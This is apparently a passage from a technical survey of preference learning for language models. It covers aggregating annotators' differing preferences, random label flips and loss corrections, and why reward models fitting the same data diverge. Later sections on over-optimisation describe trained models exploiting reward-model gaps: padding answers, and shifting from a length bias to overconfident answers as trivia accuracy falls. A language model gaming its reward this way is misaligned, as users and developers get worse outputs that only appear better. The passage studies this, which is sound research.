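Aouad and colleagues note that, under the three-option theorem's conditions on linear rewards, ordinary two-way choices already identify the direction of the average weights. When two responses have nearly the same features, every annotator's reward gap between them is small and the logistic curve is almost straight, so the choice rate is close to one half plus a quarter of the average gap. But an average gap of 0.1 moves the rate only to 52.5%, which takes many labels to detect. The amount of data that existing general-purpose estimators need also grows rapidly with the number of features.

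Aouad and colleagues get around this by adding the assumption that people's rewards are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for everyone who likes A more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less by the same amount. The majority then always chooses the response with the higher average reward. Their *sign estimator* selects the reward that agrees with as many recorded choices as possible. Unlike the usual loss, it penalizes every wrong prediction equally, however confident.

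The usual loss gives less influence to people with strong preferences. Aouad and colleagues show that if feature differences follow a normal distribution, the loss recovers a weighted average of people's rewards. Each person's weight is the typical value of p(1 − p), where p is their probability of choosing the first response. When a person's rewards for the two responses differ by 1, p(1 − p) is 0.197, and when they differ by 10, it is 0.00005. The bias remains even when people's rewards are symmetric, and the sign estimator helps in that case.

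The sign estimator doesn't help in the Pell Grant example, which is far from symmetric. If choosers make no errors, 60% choose A, so the estimator ranks A higher. Symmetry may be a reasonable assumption for tastes such as length, but it fails when a response slightly pleases many people and seriously harms a few.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 interview questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each would be to prefer one response over another in 43,834 pairs. On samples of these simulated choices, standard training produced weights 63° from the true average, and the sign estimator reduced this angle to 41°. Disagreement with the average person's preferred responses fell from 12% to 8%. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method can tolerate some departure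 from it. But one language model simulated all 200 people, and real disagreement may be larger or less symmetric. The method also recovers only the order of the average rewards, so the developer still has to choose a scale.

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use measured response times instead of assuming symmetry. They rely on the drift–diffusion model, a standard psychological model of quick decisions. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, b or −b, which determines the choice. The evidence drifts at a steady average rate v, equal to the reward gap between the two options. If response time is ignored, the probability of choosing A is σ(2bv), so the Bradley–Terry model still holds for each person.

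Response times add the missing information about intensity. With b = 0.5, people with a gap of 1 take 0.23 time units on average, while those with a gap of −10 take 0.05. In the Pell Grant example, quick rejections of A would therefore show that the minority feels much more strongly. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time and make it positive if the person chose A and negative if they chose B. The expected value of this signed weight is exactly v. Because this holds for every individual, averaging the signed weights over anonymous people gives the population's average gap. They also show how to estimate b from the response times.

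The result depends on people sharing the same boundary. A cautious person waits for more evidence and so takes longer, which would make their preference look weaker under this method. An annotator who clicks at random without reading would seem to have strong preferences. With text, reading two long answers may also take far longer than choosing between them. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for this extra time and for differing boundaries.

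They tested the method on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. At 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity between their estimate and the average of the individual fits was 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for the Bradley–Terry fit. This reduced the angle from 6° or 7° to about 4°. The improvement is small, and the task had only two features and required almost no reading. Standard preference datasets for language models do not yet include response times.

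### Should a model serve the average at all?

The average weighs a serious harm to a few people against a slight convenience for many, as the Pell Grant example seems to require. Aouad and colleagues add that the average matches the usual aim of RLHF when everyone agrees, and they cite the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 argument that a society's welfare should be a sum of individual utilities.

But giving everyone equal weight requires a common unit, and the unit in preference data comes from how consistently people choose. Suppose two camps of equal size feel equally strongly, one preferring A to B by 2 points and the other preferring B by 2. If the first camp judges twice as precisely, its inferred gap is 4, and the average favours A by 1. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the model writes A 73% of the time because A's supporters judge more precisely. Siththaranjan and colleagues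 are concerned instead that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be harmful. On that view, the Borda count's insensitivity to intensity is sometimes an advantage.

A developer could aim for the majority's choice instead. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that reward models follow majority preferences if developers replace each pair's labels with the majority vote. The same holds if each pair has only one label, though the "majority" is then a single person. With enough labels per pair, majority voting makes the target clear and keeps a few people with intense preferences from skewing it, but it would still leave the Pell Grant out.

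Other researchers reject the single target. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that the "average user" may not exist. *Mission Impossible*, also from ICML 2026, argues that no single policy can satisfy groups with conflicting moral judgments, and that a compromise can be misaligned with every group. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three alternatives: presenting the range of reasonable views, adapting to a chosen perspective, and giving answers in the proportions found in a population. Each alternative also requires deciding whose views to represent.

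These alternatives need more information than a single average does. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes methods that fit a small set of rewards whose combined choices match the observed rates. When every rate is 50%, two opposed rewards fit perfectly, but so does one reward that is indifferent between the options. A developer who built two models from such data could be building them for groups that don't exist.

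A model perhaps should also not serve some preferences, however many people hold them. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts the criticism of a single target but argues that non-negotiable limits should come before any attempt to represent people's values. *Alignment Needs Rule-Class Routing Before Preference Learning* (2026) proposes that developers decide which questions are suitable for aggregation before they combine anyone's answers. Developers cannot derive either the limits or the choice of questions from the comparisons.

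Shirali and colleagues make the mathematical case for averaging, but they call the choice of rule a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. They also advise against using a trained model to find out what a population collectively wants, even when the model's developers have estimated the average correctly.

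## How does annotator error change the inferred reward?

Suppose all annotators want the same thing and choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, but the record sometimes shows the opposite of what they meant. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, describe such *random flips* with one number, e, the probability that a label comes out reversed. If an annotator means to choose A with probability p, the record shows A when they meant A and the label is right, or when they meant B and the label is reversed:

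observed rate = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

With an error rate of e = 0.1, every choice rate moves a fifth of the way towards one half. The rate for A over B falls from 88.1% to 80.5%, and the rate for A over C falls from 98.2% to 88.6%. Inverting the logistic function then gives a reward gap of 1.42 instead of 2 between A and B, and 2.05 instead of 4 between A and C.

The larger gap shrinks more because annotators rarely prefer C to A, so about 86% of C's recorded wins over A are flips, compared with 45% of B's. No gap can appear larger than log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, because flips make even the worst response win at least 10% of its recorded comparisons. Small gaps lose about a fifth of their size, so 0.5 becomes 0.40.

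The gaps are also no longer additive. The two gaps of 1.42 sum to 2.83, but the direct comparison of A with C gives 2.05. No Bradley–Terry reward fits all three rates, so the inferred reward depends on which pairs the developer collected. The last column gives the policy trained on each inferred reward, with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities.

| Pairs compared | A–B gap | B–C gap | A–C gap | Model writes A, B, C |
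|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without flips | 2 | 2 | 4 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% |
| A–B and B–C | 1.42 | 1.42 | 2.83 | 76.8%, 18.7%, 4.5% |
| All three equally | 1.21 | 1.21 | 2.43 | 72.2%, 21.4%, 6.4% |
| A–B and A–C | 1.42 | 0.63 | 2.05 | 72.9%, 17.7%, 9.4% |
| A–C and B–C | 0.63 | 1.42 | 2.05 | 60.2%, 32.0%, 7.8% |

The inferred rewards in every row rank the responses correctly. As long as e is below one half, flips never push a choice rate across 50%, and a larger reward gap still produces a higher rate. With three responses, these two conditions are enough to preserve the order, whichever pairs annotators compare.

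Annotator error can reverse the inferred ranking of two responses that are compared only through a chain of other responses. Suppose annotators never compare A with B directly, but compare A with a terrible response worth −4, the terrible response with a poor one worth −1, and the poor one with B. The true reward gaps are 8, −3 and −3, which add up to 2, so A is better than B. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the inferred gaps are 2.19, −1.83 and −1.83, which add up to −1.47, so the fitted reward ranks B above A.

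### Three kinds of error

Random flips are equally common in easy and hard comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for a second kind of error, which becomes more common as the reward gap between two responses shrinks. A third kind, *directional error*, favours a feature such as length, confidence or agreement with the user. In the table, "harder judgments" increases the noise in every annotator's perception by 41%, and "length bias" adds 3 points to B because it is long.

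| | A over B | A over C | A–B gap | B–C gap | A–C gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added error | 88.1% | 98.2% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% random flips | 80.5% | 88.6% | 1.42 | 1.42 | 2.05 |
| Harder judgments | 80.5% | 94.4% | 1.42 | 1.42 | 2.83 |
| Length bias | 26.9% | 98.2% | −1 | 5 | 4 |

Harder judgments shrink every gap by the same factor, which is equivalent to changing the unit of reward. With random flips, the first two gaps no longer add up to the third. An unusual link function could cause the same mismatch, but the developer would at least know that something was wrong. Length bias, like the confident tone discussed earlier, causes no mismatch, and more labels from the same annotators would only strengthen the conclusion that B is the best response.

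Published noise rates usually mix these kinds of error. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects estimates that mostly lie between 20% and 40%, counting a label as noise if it contradicts a trusted judgment. But by the paper's calibration, even an annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly would contradict the true order on 20% to 25% of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and just under 30% of those in Anthropic's helpfulness data. A developer who used a published rate as e would therefore correct for many errors that the standard method already handles.

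### How precise is an estimated gap?

Liu, Shi and Sun give the information that one comparison adds about a reward. It is p(1 − p), multiplied by the squared difference between the two responses' features. For one gap estimated from n direct comparisons, this means

variance of the estimated gap ≈ 1 / [n × p(1 − p)]

Random flips bring the choice rate closer to one half, where p(1 − p) is larger, so the typical error with 100 comparisons of A and B falls from 0.31 to 0.25. But the estimate now centres on 1.42 instead of the true gap of 2. With 10,000 comparisons the typical error is 0.025, so the true gap is 23 typical errors away, and an ordinary confidence interval would be narrow and exclude it.

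A developer who knows e can correct for the flips, but the corrected estimate has more variance. With 1,000 comparisons and e = 0.1, the typical error of the corrected gap is 0.15 for A and B, compared with 0.10 without flips. For A and C it is 0.71 instead of 0.24. Matching the precision of clean labels would take 2.3 times as many comparisons for the first gap and 9 times as many for the second. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the reward that their corrected policy loses. The bound grows as 1/(1 − 2e) × √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters, so keeping it constant takes about 1.6 times as much data at 10% flips as with clean labels, and 25 times as much at 40%.

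The comparison graph affects both precision and bias. With 300 clean comparisons, the typical error in the A–C gap is 0.36 if they are split between A–B and B–C, and 0.38 if they are spread over all three pairs, a negligible difference. But with 10% flips and no correction, the estimated gap converges to 2.83 under the first design and 2.43 under the second. Comparing close pairs produces less bias because flips shrink small gaps proportionally less, and all by nearly the same factor.

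### What the error does to the trained model

The KL-regularised policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β), the formula from which Raheja and Pochhi (2026) start their comparison of training methods in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. An error of δ in a reward gap therefore multiplies the relative odds of the two responses by exp(δ/β). When annotators compare all three pairs, flipping 10% of the labels reduces the A–C gap by 1.57. With β = 1, this makes the trained model 11 times as likely to write A as C, instead of 55 times. With β = 0.5, the same error divides the odds by 23 instead of 5.

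Sometimes a smaller β corrects this. In that example, both neighbouring gaps shrank from 2 to 1.21, so training with β = 0.61 produces exactly the intended policy. No β does this when the gaps shrink by different factors, as in the last two rows of the first table. A single β also fails when some prompts have much more at stake than others. In the earlier medicine example, the wrong dose is 8 points worse than the right one. If annotators now judge it with ordinary noise, 10% flips raise the wrong dose's share of the model's answers from 0.03% to 10% at β = 1. Lowering β to 0.61 reduces this only to 2.6%.

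A smaller β increases the harm from directional error. A model trained on the length-biased rewards writes B 73% of the time at β = 1 and 88% at β = 0.5. Its average true reward falls from 2.53 to 2.24, although its average inferred reward rises. If the only errors in this example were random flips, lowering β would move the model towards A.

### Experiments with corrupted labels

Gao and colleagues made one of the first systematic measurements of how wrong labels affect preference training. They treated an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, had it label pairs of summaries and of assistant replies, and corrupted 5% to 50% of the labels. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on these labels using DPO and counted how often its outputs beat those of the starting model. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less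 than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The amount of data needed rises in a similar way, from 2.8 times the amount needed with clean labels when 20% are flipped to 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

At equal noise rates, random flips did similar harm to mistakes that were more common when the two responses had close rewards. Keeping only pairs in which one response was predicted to be chosen more than 80% of the time discarded over half the data, but it still improved the model when mistakes depended on the reward gap. It did not help with random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. The filter used the true reward, which a developer would not have. Strengthening the KL penalty generally did not help.

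Wu swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs and trained two kinds of reward model on them. The average gap in reward between chosen and rejected responses halved when 16% of labels were swapped for DeBERTa, a network with 86 million parameters, and 33% for Gemma-2-2B. By the flip formula, a gap of 4 should halve when about 10% of labels are swapped, a gap of 2 at 20% and a very small gap at 25%. DeBERTa's result is within this range, but Gemma's is above it, perhaps because one pass through the data was too little for its scores to reach the best fit, or because Wu inferred the halving point from a curve through only five swap rates.

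With DeBERTa, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of labels were swapped, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%, as one would expect if flips mostly preserve the order of the rewards while shrinking the gaps between them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similarly gentle decline. When half the training labels were arbitrary, which is equivalent to flipping a quarter of them, average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. A developer who monitors only accuracy could miss a large change in the rewards that will train the policy.

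Wu also used each corrupted reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses to 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the uncorrupted model. At 50% swaps, the picks were no better than random ones, even though the corrupted model's scores for them kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. The correlation between reward and length had risen from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30% swaps, and the rank correlation was 0.39 at 50%. Training on uninformative labels thus gave the model a preference for length that was not in the labels.

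Wu also swapped all the labels in the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, which nearly destroyed the signal. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left the signal largely intact, so the effect of errors depends on which pairs they fall in as well as how many there are. But the test exaggerates the effect of confusion alone, because people who cannot tell two responses apart would split evenly rather than always choose the worse one.

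### Loss functions that correct for flips

A developer who knows e can build it into the training loss. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues subtract a share of the loss for the reversed label:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(recorded label) − e × loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over the flips, this equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, instead put the flip formula inside the Bradley–Terry likelihood. With a = e/(1 − e), their loss is

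loss = −log {[exp(gap) + a] / [exp(gap) + 1]}

where the gap is the reward of the recorded winner minus that of the loser. If e is right, both losses recover gaps of 2 and 4 from unlimited data.

An individual label has a different effect under each loss. Suppose the model already has the correct reward gap of 4 between A and C, and the next record shows C winning. The standard loss has a gradient of size 0.98 that reduces the gap. The gradient is larger, at 1.11, under Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' loss, but correct labels compensate by increasing the gap more strongly than they do under the standard loss. The gradient is only 0.12 under Wang and colleagues' loss, which seems sensible when 86% of such records are flipped.

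*Label smoothing*, an older remedy, treats every recorded label as 90% certain. It adds e times the loss for the reversed label, whereas Ray Chowdhury and colleagues subtract it. Flips have already reduced the gap of 2 to 1.42, and smoothing reduces it further to 1.07. The gap of 4 shrinks to 1.44. Smoothing can stop a model from becoming overconfident on limited data, but it moves the inferred gaps further from their true values.

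Wang and colleagues compared these methods on Llama-3.2-3B, using Anthropic's helpfulness data and Reddit summaries with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped. The table gives each trained model's win rate against its starting model, as judged by GPT-5. The table includes Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) designed to withstand noisy pairs.

| Loss | Helpfulness: 0%, 20%, 40% flips | Summaries: 0%, 20%, 40% flips |
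|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 85.4, 80.4, 69.8 | 72.2, 64.6, 56.1 |
| Label smoothing | 85.3, 80.2, 70.9 | 69.6, 61.0, 57.0 |
| Ray Chowdhury and colleagues | 88.0, 89.3, 84.4 | 85.9, 83.5, 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2, 88.2, 81.6 | 86.8, 84.3, 82.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | 90.8, 90.4, 85.6 | 86.3, 85.3, 77.2 |

Label smoothing hardly helped, as the calculation suggests, but the losses that undo flips helped a great deal. They also beat standard DPO when the researchers flipped no labels, which Wang and colleagues attribute to noise already in the datasets. That is plausible, but the gain could have other causes. A loss that discounts strongly contradicted labels also changes training in other ways, and even annotators who fit the Bradley–Terry model produce such labels. Beating the starting model also shows only that training moved in a good direction, not that the inferred reward gaps are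 the right size.

### What happens if the assumed flip rate is wrong?

Neither paper estimates e from the data. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume it in their proofs and tune it by cross-validation, and Wang and colleagues treat the parameter a as a setting to adjust. The next table shows the gaps that either correction implies when the true flip rate is 10%.

| Assumed flip rate | A–B gap (truly 2) | A–C gap (truly 4) |
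|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.42 | 2.05 |
| 5% | 1.65 | 2.56 |
| 10% | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 11% | 2.10 | 5.17 |
| 15% | 2.67 | no finite value |

Overestimating the annotator error rate by one percentage point can add more than 1 to the inferred reward gap between A and C. If the assumed rate is 15%, annotators should choose A over C at most 85% of the time. No reward gap can produce the observed 88.6%, so the fitted gap grows without limit.

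Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the rate of flipped labels is safe with their loss. But the proof assumes that, without flips, annotators would always choose the better response. The correct reward gap between the two responses is then infinite, so a loss that drives the gap to infinity does no harm. If annotators instead follow the Bradley–Terry model with finite gaps, the guarantee covers the order of the two responses but not the size of the gap.

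### Can the data reveal the flip rate?

One pair of responses cannot reveal it. A rate of 80.5% fits a gap of 1.42 with no flips, a gap of 2 with 10% flips, or a gap of 4.7 with 19% flips. Three responses can, if annotators compare all three pairs. Let u, v and w be the share choosing the better response minus the share choosing the worse one, for A–B, B–C and A–C respectively. Flips multiply each of these by 1 − 2e, and the true gaps have to add up, which gives

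(1 − 2e)² = u × v × w / (u + v − w)

In the example, u and v are 0.609 and w is 0.771. The right-hand side is 0.64, so e is 0.1. This estimate is typically off by about 5 percentage points with 100 comparisons per pair, and by about 1.5 with 1,000. An error of even one percentage point can do a lot of damage, so a developer would need to pool many such triples.

The formula depends on the logistic curve and on a flip rate that is the same for every pair. Without the logistic curve, e cannot be separated from the link function, but the developer may not need to know e, because a constant flip rate only turns one increasing curve into another. Kallus's methods that leave the link function unspecified therefore already handle random flips, and under their conditions they recover the reward up to its scale.

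The flip rate is probably not constant. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that errors in preference data typically depend on the prompt, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous ones. If each pair can have its own flip rate, each observed choice rate depends on two unknowns, the true preference probability p and the flip rate e. The observed rate then can't even determine which response people prefer, because replacing p with 1 − p and e with 1 − e leaves it unchanged. If 80% of labels favour A, people might still mostly prefer B, with most of the labels wrong.

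In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) narrow the possibilities by predicting each pair's flip rate from the responses' lengths, their probability under the language model, and their current rewards. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback with up to 40% of the labels flipped according to such features. DPO's accuracy fell from 68% to 52%, while their method's fell from 73% to 71%. They prove that the estimated flip model converges quickly to the right one if the true choice probabilities are known. In practice, the flip model and the reward estimate each depend on the other being roughly right.

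Xu and colleagues also generated the simulated errors with a program of the same general form as the fitted flip model, which favoured the method, although they made the test harder by giving the fitted model only length features. Those features are the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between their lengths, so they do not record which response is longer. The method can therefore learn that annotators make more mistakes on long pairs, but not that they favour the longer answer, which is the directional error that most needs correcting.

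*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that reversing or smoothing noisy preference labels improves reward models if the developer can accurately identify those labels.

### Several annotators for each pair

Researchers can also recover error rates by having several people label the same pairs. Suppose each pair has one truly better response, and three annotators judge many pairs with error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. If their errors are independent, the first two agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the last two 62%. These three agreement rates determine the three error rates. *InstanT* (2023), a paper on classifying data with few labels, proves that three informative labels per item are necessary and sufficient to identify error rates that vary from item to item.

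The calculation requires the annotators' errors to be independent given the true answer. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves, in a related setting, that three labels no longer suffice without this independence. If all three annotators always choose the longer response, they agree every time and the calculation gives each of them an error rate of zero. The calculation also assumes that every pair has a definite right answer. When two responses are nearly equal, annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model will often disagree, and the calculation will count that disagreement as error.

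Liu, Shi and Sun describe models that avoid this assumption by giving each annotator a *reliability* that multiplies the reward gap, as 1/q did. The overall scale is again a convention, so the data determine only how reliable annotators are relative to each other. Some versions let reliability vary with the type of prompt, since someone who judges code well may be careless about poetry.

Annotators' relative reliability has a clear meaning only if they all share the same reward. Suppose most annotators' rewards for three answers are 4, 2 and 0, but a few annotators consistently prefer short answers, and their rewards for the same three are 0, 2 and 4. A reliability of −1 fits the second group's choices perfectly. If the developer allows only positive values, the estimate falls to almost zero and their labels barely affect the inferred reward. The low estimate would make them look careless,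 although they made no more mistakes than anyone else.

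## Why do reward models that fit the same data behave differently?

Chatbot Arena can score language models directly because it has so many comparisons. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) reports that the site had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, more than 26,000 for each model. A typical preference dataset has only half as many comparisons as responses, because each response appears in just one comparison. The data then link responses only in separate pairs, so most differences in reward between responses stay undetermined even with perfect labels.

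A reward model scores new text by generalising from the comparisons it was trained on. It turns each prompt and response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text, and computes the reward from that list. Training on a comparison of two responses therefore also changes the scores of other responses with similar embeddings. The network, not the annotators, determines which responses have similar embeddings, so two networks can fit the same choices and still score new text differently.

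Sun and colleagues prove that if the true reward is a smooth function of a known embedding, a network's reward gaps approach the true ones over a large part of the embedding space as the data grow. The guaranteed rate can be very slow. For a reward with two well-behaved derivatives and an embedding of only ten numbers, halving the bound on the error can take about 4,000 times as much data, and real embeddings have thousands of numbers. A network may do far better than its bound, but the theorem bounds the error only on responses like those in the training data.

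### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't have to recover the true gaps in reward between responses, because any reward that ranks the responses correctly has the same best response. They tried an ordinary classifier, which takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. They used the predicted log-odds of winning as the reward.

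"Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling" compares reward models trained as classifiers with ones trained on the Bradley–Terry loss, in more than 12,000 training runs. An existing reward model simulated the annotator on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and each new reward model then chose the response it scored highest out of 500. The classifiers usually chose better responses, but the Bradley–Terry models did when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated annotator followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, at varying noise levels, so a wrong link function cannot explain the classifiers' advantage, which must come from how the methods generalise from limited data.

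Comparisons across prompts helped too. Sun and colleagues trained reward models on pairs made from the two middle-ranked of ten responses to a prompt. These models were often of little use, and comparing responses to different prompts instead improved them substantially. The gain was much smaller when each pair joined the best response with the worst. Random pairs had reward gaps about as small as the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary datasets may well have the same weakness. However, the simulated annotator was built to score responses to every prompt on one scale, and the experiment does not show that people can do this.

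A reward model only needs to rank responses correctly to pick the best of 500, but training a policy also depends on the size of the gaps between their rewards. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning is slow whenever the reward varies little among the responses the language model is likely to write, no matter how accurately the reward model ranks responses.

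In an experiment on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, with all rewards put on a common scale, a reward model with perfect ranking but small gaps between its rewards raised the true reward more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an inferred reward beat training on the true one. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the inferred rewards than under the true one, and sometimes fell.

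### When quality and length rise together

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, quality and length. Response A has a quality of 2, B of 1 and C of 0. A is 200 words longer than C, and B is 100 words longer. If the true weights are 2 per point of quality and 0 per 100 words beyond C's length, the rewards are the usual 4, 2 and 0. But any two weights that add up to 2 give the same rewards. The table also shows two responses that are not in the data, a version of A cut to C's length and a version of C with 500 words of padding.

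| Weight on quality, on 100 words | A | B | C | Short A | Padded C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 (true) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 0, 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3, −1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | −5 |

All four rewards have the same loss and the same accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind. Even unlimited comparisons of A, B and C would not distinguish them.

Training still produces one answer. If both weights start at zero, every comparison pushes them by the same amount, and they end at 1 and 1. If the annotators stay the same but the network counts length in tens of words instead, the length feature is ten times larger and its weight gets ten times the push. Length then accounts for 99% of the reward gap between A and B.

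Quality and length are rarely perfectly correlated in real data, so enough comparisons will separate their effects if the network can measure quality exactly. If it can't, it also gives weight to length, which helps predict the part of quality that its measure misses. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates preferences that depend only on content, with a weight of 2, while a hidden factor affects both content and length. A regression on estimated content and length gives length a weight of about 0.53. More data would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the true weight of zero.

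### Equal accuracy, different choices

Eisenstein and colleagues showed in 2023 that reward models with similar accuracy can rank responses differently. They pretrained a language model five times, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each copy. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. At the largest model size, they averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

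Some of those disagreements may be harmless, since the top two of 16 responses can be nearly equal. The scores are stronger evidence. When one reward model scored a response highest, others from the same pretraining run gave it higher scores than those from different runs did. All of them were trained on the same human preference data, so the difference came from pretraining. Reinforcement learning against one of the reward models then increased the disagreement.

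Reward models can diverge even when they differ only in their final layer. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten final layers separately on the same data, on top of the same frozen model, to convert its embeddings into rewards. The variance of their rewards for the same response averaged more than 4, which means a typical spread of about 2, as large as the gap between A and B. Differences in the constants added to their rewards did not account for this spread.

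Benchmark scores don't capture many of these differences. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark was a good predictor of how well it chose among several samples. In reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same model family. Razin and colleagues similarly found that which of four public reward models worked best depended on the language model being trained.

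### Training seeks out what the data left open

*Over-optimisation* is training that keeps raising the inferred reward after the true reward has stopped rising or begun to fall. Suppose the reference model writes A, B and C each 33.3% of the time and the padded version of C 0.1% of the time. The developer trains this model on a reward that fits the data perfectly, the one with weights of 1 and 1.

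| β | Model writes padded C | Average inferred reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.7% | 3.71 | 3.68 |
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 3.98 | 3.88 |
| 0.2 | 30.8% | 4.31 | 2.77 |
| 0.1 | 98.5% | 4.99 | 0.06 |

Mild training against a reward model helps, because most of what the language model writes still resembles the preference data. Stronger training makes the language model more likely to produce rare responses whose rewards the data did not determine and which the reward model happens to score too high. Scoring an unseen response too low does much less damage, because training only makes that response rarer.

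The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the pattern to experiments from 2023 in which the gap between inferred and true reward grew predictably with the strength of optimisation. Later work also found the pattern in DPO and similar methods, sometimes before training had completed one pass through the data. DPO's loss leaves the same responses unconstrained.

Subtracting a known bias from the reward can reduce that bias while making other behavior worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty on length. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when they trained without the penalty. They conclude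 that training had moved from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. Accuracy may also have fallen because shorter answers left less room to get the facts right. In either case, a developer who checked only length would have missed the problem.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a real improvement from a bias that has moved elsewhere, even if the score uses the true reward. In the proof, one corrected reward improves the model trained from one reference model and harms the model trained from another, with identical test results in both cases, because training reaches different responses from each reference model.

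### Several reward models at once

If reward models disagree where the preference data don't constrain the reward, a developer can train several and distrust responses on which they disagree. In the two-feature example, the four rewards in the first table agree about A, B and C, but their values for the padded response range from −5 to 10.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging reward models helps, and helps more when the models come from different pretraining runs. When they used a single reward model to pick the best of several summaries, the chosen summary beat the starting model's output 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models that shared a pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90%.

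But networks trained in similar ways can share an error. If all five gave quality and length weights of 1 each, they would all score the padded response at 5. Something like this happened when Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant on the average of five reward models. Lists appeared in about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the data, but in about half of the trained model's answers. Summaries doubled in length. An ensemble adds no information about what people want, and it reveals a question the data leave open only when its members happen to score responses differently.

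### Comparisons that separate the features

One well-chosen comparison can supply the missing information. If an annotator judges A and the shortened A equally good, the weight on length must be zero, so the weight on quality must be 2. Several methods add such ties to the training data, and *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) chooses them by how much each is likely to reduce the reward model's reliance on the unwanted feature. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) mixes natural comparisons with constructed ones. However, the developer has to suspect the feature first, and an annotator with a length bias would not report a tie.

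Annotators can also give their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tested this on robot tasks with 200 to 2,000 comparisons. A method that used the stated reasons kept improving with more comparisons, while standard methods soon stopped because further comparisons of the same kind strengthened their reliance on irrelevant features. In the PRISM example about the South African president, we would know why the annotator preferred the second answer if they had given a reason.

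Hidden differences between users can still bias all these methods. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that a user's expertise may affect both which responses they see and which they prefer. A feature common in experts' conversations could then seem to cause a preference that comes from their expertise.

### Learning which factors are relevant

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to avoid naming the irrelevant features in advance. Its network, CausalRM, splits the embedding into two parts and computes the reward from only one of them. A second predictor learns to predict the annotators' choices from the other part, and training changes the embedding to make those predictions fail.

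They prove that the relevant factors are identifiable, up to a reversible recoding, under these conditions:

- the embedding preserves all the relevant and irrelevant factors;
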